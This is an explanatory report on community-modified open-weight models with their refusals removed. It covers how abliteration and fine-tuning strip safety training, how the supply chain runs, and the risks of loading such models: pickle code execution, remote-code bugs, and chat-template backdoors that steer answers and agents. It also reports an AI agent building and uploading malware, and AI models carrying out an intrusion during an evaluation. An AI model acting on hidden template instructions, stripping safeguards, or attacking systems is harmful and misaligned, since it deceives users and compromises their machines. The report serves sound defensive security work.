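# Provenance and trust in community-modified open-weight models with safety removed

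## What is a refusal-removed model, and how does it reach a user?

A large language model is a program that writes text, and nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. Anthropic does this with Claude, so people can use Claude only through an online service, which the company can update, restrict or withdraw. Other developers, including Meta, Alibaba and Mistral AI, publish the weights as files. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run such an open-weight model, alter it and pass it on. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, points out that the developer cannot recall it. According to the same article, organisations choose open models because of cost, privacy, regulation, and the wish to run a capable system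 on their own machines under their own law.

Most chat models decline some requests. Developers train this behaviour into the weights once the model can generate text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model is trained to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers that would score well. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and adjusts the weights directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Neither method is precise. Some harmful requests get through, and users complain that chatbots refuse innocent ones, as NPR reported in May 2026 in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026).

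A refusal-removed model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it seldom declines requests. Its uploader will often label it "uncensored" or "abliterated". Because refusal is encoded in the weights, anyone who has them can change it. Some modifiers fine-tune the model, training it further on examples that contain no refusals. Others merge the weights of an already altered model with those of another. Abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration") edits the weights directly, without retraining. According to the short history in *What does abliteration actually cost*, Eric Hartford released a fine-tuned model, Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, in 2023, and abliteration followed in 2024, after Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal activity governs refusal. In late 2025 the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published Heretic,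 a tool that automates abliteration.

Removing refusals differs from jailbreaking, where a user words a prompt to get past the refusals of an unaltered model. Removal is permanent and is copied with the model file. It is also incomplete, which is why the definition includes "seldom". Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey in the journal Future Internet, tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied, in part or in full, with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

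### From the developer to the user's computer

Several people or organizations typically handle a model between the company that trained it and the person who runs it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the newest large study of this supply chain, traces Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition from one end of the chain to the other.

The chain began when Mistral AI, a French developer, published a base model with about 24 billion weights. At this stage the developer sets the weights, the licence, the file format and the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Early releases often used pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. Since mid-2023 the most common format has been safetensors, which holds only numbers and a short description of them. The developer's release usually leaves the best record in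 the chain, because it comes from a known company's own account and anyone can compare later versions with it.

Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, then commissioned the creator of the Dolphin family to make a version without the refusals by fine-tuning and weight editing. A modifier can change any of the model's weights, as well as its template, settings and name. The modifier also writes the main account of these changes, a description page called the model card, but doesn't have to include much. The card for *Qwen3-14B-abliterated*, from the prolific modifier huihui-ai, is fairly good. It identifies the base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, recommends the altered version for research and testing, warns that it has no default safety guarantees, and disclaims responsibility for any consequences.

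Many model cards don't fully describe how the model was modified. 10a Labs found no sign of the technique in the metadata of 21% of original refusal-removed models, and for another 17% could tell only that the modifier had used some form of abliteration. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 562 of 1,620 models trained or fine-tuned to answer freely came with a statement of the training method, and 180 of 548 abliterated models came with a reference to the script used. Lin's team had to infer the nature of many models from related models. The card for one, ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, gave no information on safeguards but listed a training dataset known for harmful content.

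After the modifier comes the repackager. A model of 24 billion weights takes up about 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and a mid-range graphics card has room for 16 to 24. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that at 4 bits the same model shrinks to about 12 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy. Most repackagers of refusal-removed models put the result into GGUF, a single-file format for running models locally that packs the weights together with settings and a chat template. Sokhansanj found GGUF files in at least 4,609 of 8,608 repositories. (A repository is a folder on the hub that usually holds one model.)

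Accounts such as mradermacher, bartowski and Triangle104 have posted 73 repackaged copies of the Venice model on Hugging Face. Quantization alters nearly every number in the file, so even an honest repackager's copy will not match the modifier's version bit for bit, and a direct comparison of the two cannot show whether the repackager changed anything else. A repackager can also replace the template or the settings. Usually the only remaining record is the copy's name and a pointer to the repository it came from. In 6.3% of the entries that 10a Labs collected, even the base model was impossible to identify, mostly because a repackager had copied a model with an invented name and no metadata.

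The modifier and the repackager are usually strangers. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that remove refusals and at least 1,011 that repackage the results. Only 24% of the modifiers also repackage, and the study found no sign of explicit coordination between the groups. The largest repackager, mradermacher, runs a partly automated service and takes requests from the public. So whoever runs the account that a user downloads from usually has no first-hand knowledge of how the modifier altered the weights. It can also be unclear how many people run an account. Sokhansanj took mradermacher for a single contributor, while 10a Labs noted that the account describes itself as a team.

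Chains of modification can be longer than this. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the whole of Hugging Face, found that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their origin. Merging makes a model's origin even harder to trace. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play model whose maker merged six models in three stages, so a user would need six histories to know where it came from. Two of the six already lacked safeguards.

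Most users find these models through a hub. The largest, Hugging Face, has more than 3 million models and over 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), in which Nvidia's chief executive announced a $12.93 billion agreement to buy the site. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. A hub can label a model, put it behind a login or take it down. It also keeps an account name, dates, tags and a list of files for each model. These records help show when a model appeared and under what pseudonym, but they seldom establish who uploaded it. Reposted copies can also lose the original's access conditions. For example, a developer may require people to log in before downloading a model, but a third party who reposts it does not have to.

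When an account disappears, much of its record is lost. Triangle104 had published 936 repackaged copies when 10a Labs collected the data for its study. The account's profile and models later vanished from Hugging Face, but further copies made by others stayed in circulation, some of them on other hubs. Lin and colleagues traced a third of the models they identified to at least one of five other platforms. Ollama, which offers a model library and a program to run the models, is a major route into applications. In the 10a Labs study, 43% of the GitHub projects refer to Ollama in their documentation, and 14% refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face.

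The last step is the program on the user's own machine, such as Ollama or llama.cpp. It opens the file, applies the chat template and adds settings that affect the answers, often including standing instructions that the user never sees. Changing these settings can make the same weights behave quite differently. The only record at this point is a local log, if the program keeps one. When a company runs the model for its customers, they may have no record of which model they are using. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, offered two Dolphin models under the names "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", and Lin and colleagues identified them only by reading user discussions on Discord.

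### How many there are

Hugging Face hosted about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. These figures come from an NPR story on WYSU, which drew on research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. Other counts differ because they cover different things. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, and the French web developer Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, both got their recent counts from simple searches.

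| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, repackaged copies and merges, counted separately | 3,471, 8,164 and 547 |
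| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with the tag "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | over 6,500 |
| Guézennec | September 2026 | Models that carry the word "abliterated" | 8,159 |

The counts depend heavily on the definition used. Searching for "roleplay" catches models tuned for fiction whose refusals may be intact, and any keyword search misses altered models with neutral names. Lin's team used the broadest definition, which includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official release whose developer had added no moderation to remove. That model had almost 20 million downloads, close to half the total that Sokhansanj tallied for all 8,608 repositories. The two searches from 2026 used methods too different for the gap between July and September to be read as growth.

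Copies also inflate every total. Fewer than three in ten repositories in the 10a Labs data are originals, and about 75% of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed versions of others. The rate of new originals is therefore a better measure of pace. 10a Labs put it at roughly 89 a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared and roughly 338 a month in the four and a half months after. These are estimates, since the firm sorted its repositories with a single pass of a language model and did not check the results against human judgement. On any of these counts, refusal-removed models make up well under 1% of what Hugging Face hosts.

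Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025. Five accounts had 60.6% of them, and twenty had 85.8%. (The survey's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of providers, but the detailed results show that it belongs to five accounts.) The account mradermacher alone had 21.5%. The totals can count one user several times, because someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine downloads it again each time, and they leave out 837 repositories with no download data. But the imbalance is too large for these errors to explain. Refusal removal is spread across many more people, and 61% of the modifiers that 10a Labs identified had published only one model. A typical download therefore comes from a busy, well-known repackager, but the person who modified the model may have no track record.

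### Who uses them, and why

Much of the demand comes from people whose ordinary work resembles what models have learned to refuse. Security staff study malware and write test attacks on their own systems, and Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* (2025) says guardrails make many models less useful for this work. An NCITE scientist told NPR that police may use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. Safety researchers need models that answer so they can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. On 31 August 2026, a start-up called Abliteration released a commercial model for this market, an altered version of GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the company offers it for offensive security and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses)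 and is courting developers who find mainstream models too cautious. The report also quotes a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who objects to American companies selling dangerous capabilities without oversight.

Others want privacy, fiction or an answer the original model would refuse to give. Sexual role-play is the largest specialised use. Lin and colleagues found it mentioned in the descriptions or tags of 3,446 models, and medical advice or anatomy in those of 390. Some people object on principle to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss. Weidmann, who built Heretic, told NPR that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate", and argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power becomes permanent.

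Criminals and extremists use them as well. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums that advertised or recommended such models, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. The NPR story cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. In April 2026, researchers and students brought altered models to Capitol Hill and let members of Congress ask the models about attacks and explosives (NCITE, 2026).

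Nobody knows how common each use of these models is, because they run on private machines and neither the developer nor the hub can see the conversations. Public software gives a partial view. 10a Labs classed 25% of 1,643 GitHub projects built on such models as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the biggest group. Lin and colleagues had two reviewers read a smaller set of 229 projects by hand. They judged most to be benign in purpose and 14 (6%) to be malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. Different sorting rules probably explain as much of the gap between 25% and 6% as any change in what people build.

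### Three separate questions of trust

Anyone who runs the file, for whatever reason, takes on risks that have little to do with what they plan to ask the model. Three questions summarize these risks.

A malicious model file can compromise the computer that loads it, even if the model inside works well. The risk depends on the file's format, what else the uploader included, and the program that reads it.

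A model file that is safe to open may still not be what its uploader says it is. It may contain a different base model, changes that the model card leaves out, or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a condition set by an attacker is met. The evidence for checking the uploader's description is provenance, the verifiable record of where a model came from, who changed it and how.

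Editing a model's weights to remove refusals may also make it less capable, less truthful or less able to tell when it is likely to be wrong, so an honest uploader can publish a damaged model without knowing it. Only tests against the base model can show whether this has happened, and a model that passes them may still contain a backdoor.

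## Can loading a model run a stranger's code?

Loading a model can run a stranger's code. Weights are only numbers, but a program has to read them from a file and build a working model around them, and an attacker can get code into that process. The weights may come in a format that can contain instructions, the user may allow Python files from the repository to run, or the loading program may have a bug that runs those files without permission. The code then has the same access to the computer as the person who loaded the model. It can usually read that person's documents, saved passwords and cloud account keys, and it can install more software.

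People who run GGUF files in Ollama or llama.cpp mostly avoid these problems, although GGUF files have their own risks, such as malicious chat templates and data appended after the weights. The people most exposed load models through Python, usually with PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, or Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models from its site.

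### Pickle files

A Python program holds a model in memory as linked objects, including tables of numbers, lists and settings. Pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects, writes a file of instructions for rebuilding them. Python loads the file by carrying out those instructions in order.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the reader as a small virtual machine that keeps intermediate results on a stack. Some instructions put a simple value on the stack. Others find a Python function by name, call it and put its result on the stack. After the last instruction, the object on top of the stack is the finished model.

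Some objects are hard to save as plain values, so pickle lets their programmer name a function that rebuilds them. For example, a table of weights might come with a function that reads the numbers back from disk. But Python will call almost any function that a pickle names, including one that passes commands to the operating system. A hostile command therefore runs as soon as the victim opens the file, before they type a prompt. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, in which case nothing looks wrong. Security researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011.

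PyTorch's main defence is a restricted loader, which opens a pickle only if every function it names is on a short approved list. PyTorch added the loader as an option in version 1.13 and made it the default in 2.6. Kellas and colleagues tested the loader on 84 malicious pickles, some real and some made for research, and on 252 harmless ones. It blocked all 84 malicious pickles, but also 95 of the harmless ones, because they needed functions that were not on the list.

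That second number probably overstates the inconvenience, since the harmless files came from 16 particular libraries. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that the restricted loader would not open. People still downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. To load the blocked files, users must approve the extra functions or turn the restriction off, and some libraries turn it off for them.

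Flair, a library for analysing text, is one of these. Hugging Face's scanner marks some functions in a popular Flair model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to go through the model's instructions and then read Flair's source code to establish that the model was harmless. Few downloaders would do that for every model. Their tool, PickleBall, is meant to automate the work by using a library's source code to determine which functions its models need. It blocked the same 84 malicious files and rejected 51 harmless ones.

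The restricted loader has had flaws too. CVE-2025-32434, a vulnerability made public in April 2025, let a specially made file run code even with the restriction on. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. PyTorch 2.6 fixed the vulnerability. On older versions, turning the restriction on by hand does not give the same protection.

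### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement format that contains no instructions to run. The file begins with a table that lists the name, dimensions, number type and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. A loader reads the table and copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to specify a function call.

The loader also checks that the table accounts for the whole file. A block of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers at 2 bytes each must occupy exactly 2,000,000 bytes. The blocks must follow one another without gaps or overlaps, and the last must end where the file ends. If any bytes are missing or left over, the loader stops with an error. This makes it hard to hide a second file, such as a program, in space the table does not list. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has been through independent security audits.

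Safetensors prevents only the weight file itself from running code when loaded. The weights can still produce harmful behaviour, and the repository can contain other files that run code. Owners who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository for people with older software, so a user who downloads the whole repository gets both.

### How common pickle still is

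Pickle remains common across Hugging Face. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) examined 22,834 model files and found 59% in formats they considered unsafe, which included pickle and every other format except safetensors. Kellas and colleagues studied only pickle. In March 2025, they found it in 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 21% of those 16,661 had no other format. (The paper also counts 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% if that count is from the same month.) Among the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle.

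Hugging Face has tried to speed up the move to safetensors with a tool that converts a model and sends the owner a request to add the new file. As of January 2025, owners had not accepted 83.5% of these requests, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). Some of those owners may have stopped maintaining their repositories.

These counts cover every kind of model, including speech and image models, and chat models have switched to safetensors faster than average. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released in that format. Pickle files tend to reappear when other people modify the models. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. A user doesn't need that file to run the model, but opening it carries the same risk as opening pickled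 weights.

There seems to be no measurement of how often refusal-removed models use pickle. Recent ones probably use it less than the average model on the site, given how people make them. Many circulate as GGUF files, which do not use pickle. Abliteration usually starts from safetensors weights and involves no training, so it produces no pickled file of training settings. Fine-tuned versions are more likely to include one, and "uncensored" models from early 2023 were made when pickle was the normal format for weights. A downloader can check a single model by looking at its file list, where the names of pickled weights usually end in .bin, .pt, .pth or .ckpt.

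### Python files in the repository

Some models need extra code to run. A settings file is enough to describe a network made of standard parts, but a developer who invents a new part also has to supply the Python code for it. DeepSeek did this for R1 by putting the Python files in the same repository as the weights.

Transformers does not run Python files from a model's repository by default. It stops with an error unless the user sets trust_remote_code to "true". With that setting, the library downloads the files and runs them with the user's full privileges. This code is separate from the weights, so it can take over a computer even if all the weights are in safetensors.

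*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Almost two thirds of the models in those repositories generate text. The number of new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. It is unknown how many of the repositories with custom code are malicious. A search for known malware patterns flagged 7% of them, but most of the matches were to an ordinary file format for 3D graphics. The study also compared the protections on five model hubs and found that none fully isolates this code from the rest of the user's machine when it runs.

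One attack they describe suits refusal-removed models especially well. The attacker copies a well-known model, adds malicious code to its Python files and uploads it as an improved version. With most software, a modified copy from an unknown account would look suspicious. People who want a refusal-removed model are looking for a modified copy, so the attacker needs no further disguise.

Users can compare the altered model with the developer's release. Removing refusals changes a model's weights but not its structure. If Transformers can load the developer's release without custom code, it should be able to load the altered version without it too, and an error saying that trust_remote_code is required is then a reason to stop. If the developer's release includes Python files, those in the altered version should normally be identical.

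### Bugs that bypass the user's choice

In June and July 2026, security companies reported several bugs in Hugging Face's libraries that let a repository's code run without the user's permission. The most serious one for language models was CVE-2026-4372 in Transformers. Every model comes with a plain-text settings file. Pluto Security found that Transformers accepted every setting in that file, including an internal one that outsiders were never supposed to control. An uploader could use this setting to make Transformers fetch Python code from another repository and run it without warning the user.

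The bug affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2, and only on computers that also had kernels, an optional package that speeds up models on graphics cards. (The entry from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security traced the faulty code to 4.56.0.) Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions in the six months before the fix. Far fewer people were at risk, because kernels had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and automated systems download the same software repeatedly. Pluto Security replies that people with kernels installed tend to run the servers that hold the most valuable data, which is plausible but doesn't increase the number of people exposed.

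Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto Security reported the problem. The release notes mentioned it in half a line, among routine repairs. The public entry for the bug appeared on 24 May, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) dates Pluto Security's full report to 4 June. For most of the spring, users could install the fix but had little reason to think it was urgent. Nearly three months after its release, about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

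A second Transformers bug, in the code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, became public on 3 June. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes how settings inside a hostile repository could override the user's decision to block remote code. Few people who download chat models will load LightGlue, but the bug is a sign that the same check can fail in more than one part of the library.

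*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), published on 27 July, describes a set of bugs in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Diffusers checked a repository for custom code and then loaded the files in a separate step. If the check did not recognise a file as code, or if the uploader changed the repository between the two steps, the code ran without permission. Version 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released about three months before *FaceHugger* appeared, moved the check to the point where the code loads. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Diffusers CogView4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a pickle-related flaw in the way Diffusers read one type of saved model.

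Zaban and Shani found a related weakness in Transformers, which affects people who have allowed remote code. Someone may read a repository's Python files, approve them as safe, and then receive a newer version that the uploader has just added. Transformers prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem. A user can avoid it by specifying one recorded version of the repository, known as a revision, so that later changes have no effect.

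Neither Pluto Security nor Zaban and Shani names a victim of these bugs. But an intruder exploited a similar weakness on Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that was processing it, and the intruder then collected passwords and keys for other systems. OpenAI later said that its models had carried out the intrusion during an evaluation in which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models.

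### The attacks found so far

The known attacks on people who load models have mostly been small. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two pickle-based models on Hugging Face that connected to an attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. ReversingLabs had reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. The models looked like a trial run, because neither imitated a popular model and PyTorch's normal loading function could not open them.

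Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes an account that had posted several malicious pickle files. Opening one installed a program that let the attacker control the computer remotely. Three of the files were smaller than 2 kilobytes, too small to contain a useful model. Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files when Rapid7 found them. Rapid7 names no victims.

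Such an attack now takes little effort. In the newest case, which the security company JFrog described on 24 November 2026, an AI agent built, uploaded and tested a group of repositories. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent, called ARTEX and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, published a fake version of a small Llama model. The repository's Python files and two pickles contained the same code to steal passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded the model. The repository also included an attack through the chat template.

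Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The code worked as intended and posted the agent's own keys and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers found them. About five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model aimed at companies that run models for customers. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The places set up to receive stolen data were empty, and JFrog knew of no real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

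A much more popular malicious repository relied on neither a pickle file nor a software bug. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. According to Pluto Security's account, victims had to run a script from the repository themselves. The script stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. The number of people who ran it is unknown and may be far below the number of downloads.

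Unlike these cases, a campaign that came to light on 27 November 2026 specifically targeted people who wanted a model without refusals. That day, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads. All five were offered as "uncensored", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). In 2025, Kellas and colleagues wrote that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. The two campaigns from November 2026 suggest that attackers are now turning to other methods, so avoiding pickle is no longer enough protection.

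### Why scanners missed some of them

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, and its main tool for pickles, Picklescan, looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Python has so many functions that such a list is never complete, and an attacker needs only one that it omits. Kellas and colleagues tested two other scanners on their 84 malicious files. ModelScan, which also uses a list, missed 9. ModelTracer, which monitors what a model does as it loads, missed 40, mainly because it did not flag reading and writing files. The restricted loader caught all 84 because it blocks everything that is not on its approved list.

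Scanners can also read a file differently from the program that loads it. The pickles that ReversingLabs found were damaged partway through. Picklescan first checked whether a file was valid, and reported an error if it was not. Python runs each instruction as it reaches it, without checking the whole file first, so the hostile instructions at the start ran before it reached the damage. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that two other scanners on the site found no problem with the files. Hugging Face has since changed Picklescan to handle damaged files.

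The second model from the ARTEX agent drew no warning because it had no weights for a pickle scanner to examine. The hostile code was in its Python files. A clean scan result therefore means only that the scanner recognised nothing dangerous in the files it looked at.

ThreatRoundup notes that PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, would have blocked the pickles in the agent's first model. It would not have blocked the Python files, but those ran only if the user allowed remote code. Someone who has current versions of PyTorch and Transformers and leaves both settings at their defaults is therefore safe from most of the attacks described so far, though not from scripts they run by hand. But both settings have failed before, and Pluto Security recommends treating every model load as if it could run code.

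It is safer to load an unfamiliar model in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that holds no passwords or keys and has no outgoing network connection. A home user can download the files, then disconnect the virtual machine from the network before opening them. Hostile code might still run, but it would have little to steal and no way to send it out.

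## What can be hidden in a GGUF file besides the weights?

A GGUF file can contain hidden instructions to the model in its chat template and a complete malicious program after the end of the weights. Neither takes over the computer when the file loads, so GGUF is still safer to open than pickle. But the instructions can change what the model writes, and the user, or software acting for the user, may then run something harmful. Researchers had shown most of this in the laboratory by early 2026. In November 2026, attackers tried it on people looking for uncensored models.

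### The parts of a GGUF file

According to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the official specification, a GGUF file starts with a short header that gives the format version and the lengths of two lists. One list is the metadata, a set of named values that includes the type of network, the vocabulary and the chat template. The other gives the name, dimensions, number format and starting position of each tensor, which is a block of weights. The tensors themselves follow after some padding and take up almost the whole file.

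The metadata can also list the author, the licence, the person who quantized the model and the repository it came from, but these fields are not reliable evidence of provenance. The specification requires only a few technical values, such as the type of network. An uploader can leave the rest out or type in anything, including someone else's name.

The list of tensors also shows where the weights end. Suppose the weights start at byte 6,000,000, and the last tensor starts 4,000,000,000 bytes later and is 100,000,000 bytes long. The weights then end at byte 4,106,000,000. If the file is 4,117,470,000 bytes long, the last 11.47 million bytes do not belong to the model. Padding might explain a few extra bytes, but 11.47 million are enough to hold a whole program.

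llama.cpp and LM Studio, another program for running GGUF models, read only the positions given in the list. According to Düzgün, they ignore everything after the last tensor and give no warning. A safetensors loader would refuse such a file. The extra data does nothing by itself, however. Something else has to take it out of the model file and start it.

### How a chat template can change the prompt

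A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled as coming from the user, the model or the "system" (standing instructions from whoever set up the program). The model instead reads one continuous text, with particular markers between messages that its developer trained it to expect. The chat template converts the list into this text by writing out each message with the right markers, then adding the marker that opens the model's next turn. The chat program runs the template again before every reply.

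Some templates are hundreds of lines long because they also describe the tools a model may use, switch reasoning modes on and off, and handle images. Most are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with loops and conditions. A condition can test what the user has typed, so a template can insert an extra system instruction when the latest message contains a chosen phrase. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template.

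This is a backdoor, even though the weights are unaltered. Chatting with the model will not reveal it unless the user happens to type the trigger phrase, because the model otherwise receives the normal prompt. Even then, the chat window does not show the extra instruction, which is placed at the very start of the prompt, among the system instructions that developers train models to follow. A filter that checks the user's messages will miss it because the user did not write it.

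An attacker can add a backdoor to a GGUF file's chat template without access to the model's training. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who downloads a legitimate GGUF model, edits the template and uploads the result. The backdoors in the paper added fewer than ten lines.

Early versions of llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, put no restrictions on templates, so a malicious one could run any command on the computer. Version 0.2.72 fixed this, and JFrog says Ollama is not affected. The fix limits what a template can do to the computer, but a template can still add text to the prompt, because every template has to do that.

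Models in other formats can have poisoned templates too. A safetensors repository usually keeps the template in a small separate file that anyone can open in a text editor, while a GGUF file stores it among several gigabytes of other data. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* recommends comparing the template that a repository displays with the one inside the GGUF file, because the two can differ and chat programs use the one in the file.

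### What a poisoned template can do

Fogel's team tested eighteen models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, from seven families that included Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Each model answered 500 simple factual questions using the original template and the poisoned one, each with and without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction told the model to give wrong answers that sounded right.

The models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average with the original template and no trigger, but only 14.8% with the poisoned template and the trigger. The trigger or the poisoned template alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average, though by as much as 6 for GPT-OSS-20B. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for his son, the triggered model answered that he wanted Tesla to be a doctor, but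 the right answer is the priesthood.

The averages conceal large differences between models, as these results from Fogel and colleagues show.

| Model | Accuracy in normal use | Accuracy with poisoned template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
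| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral-8B | 88.4% | 29.2% |

In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, larger models of the same generation gave more wrong answers when triggered. Fogel and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at following instructions extends to hidden ones. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. The two Mistral models, which are almost the same size, gave very different results. But nothing in the data suggests that choosing a more capable model gives any protection.

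In another test, the hidden instruction told the models to include the attacker's web link in their answers. The models did so 90% of the time when the link was in plain view, 81% when it was in a part of the text that a web page does not display, and 67% when it was encoded. The abstract gives a success rate of over 80%, but the rate for encoded links was lower. Without the trigger, the link almost never appeared.

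The program used to run the model made little difference. When the team repeated the tests on three of the models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, success rates differed by less than 5% on average. Similar results are expected because all four programs run the template before passing the prompt to the model.

None of the eighteen models had its refusals removed. Removing refusals changes the weights, and the attack depends on the template, so it should also work on altered models, though its success rate on them is unknown.

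### When the model can act

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it browse the web, edit files or run commands. A hidden instruction is more dangerous in an agent because it can work without fooling a human. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 agent tasks with three models on two existing benchmarks. About a quarter combined the poisoned template with the trigger, and the rest were controls.

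On the first benchmark, AgentDojo, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 68.9% of triggered episodes with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or reached its text limit before it finished reasoning, so its lower rate does not mean that it recognised the attack. When the attack succeeded, Qwen3-8B mentioned the hidden instruction in its written reasoning and gave it priority.

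The second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, measured how often an agent would use a tool supplied by the attacker. Mistral-8B used it in 83.0% of triggered episodes. GPT-OSS-20B used it in 33.5%, but it also did so in 17.2% of ordinary episodes, so the template accounts for only about half of its triggered rate.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the attack got past every defence the benchmarks offer is slightly too strong. One defence reduced Mistral-8B's rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks, so it would be useless in practice. The two others tested on that benchmark lowered the rate by less than 5 percentage points.

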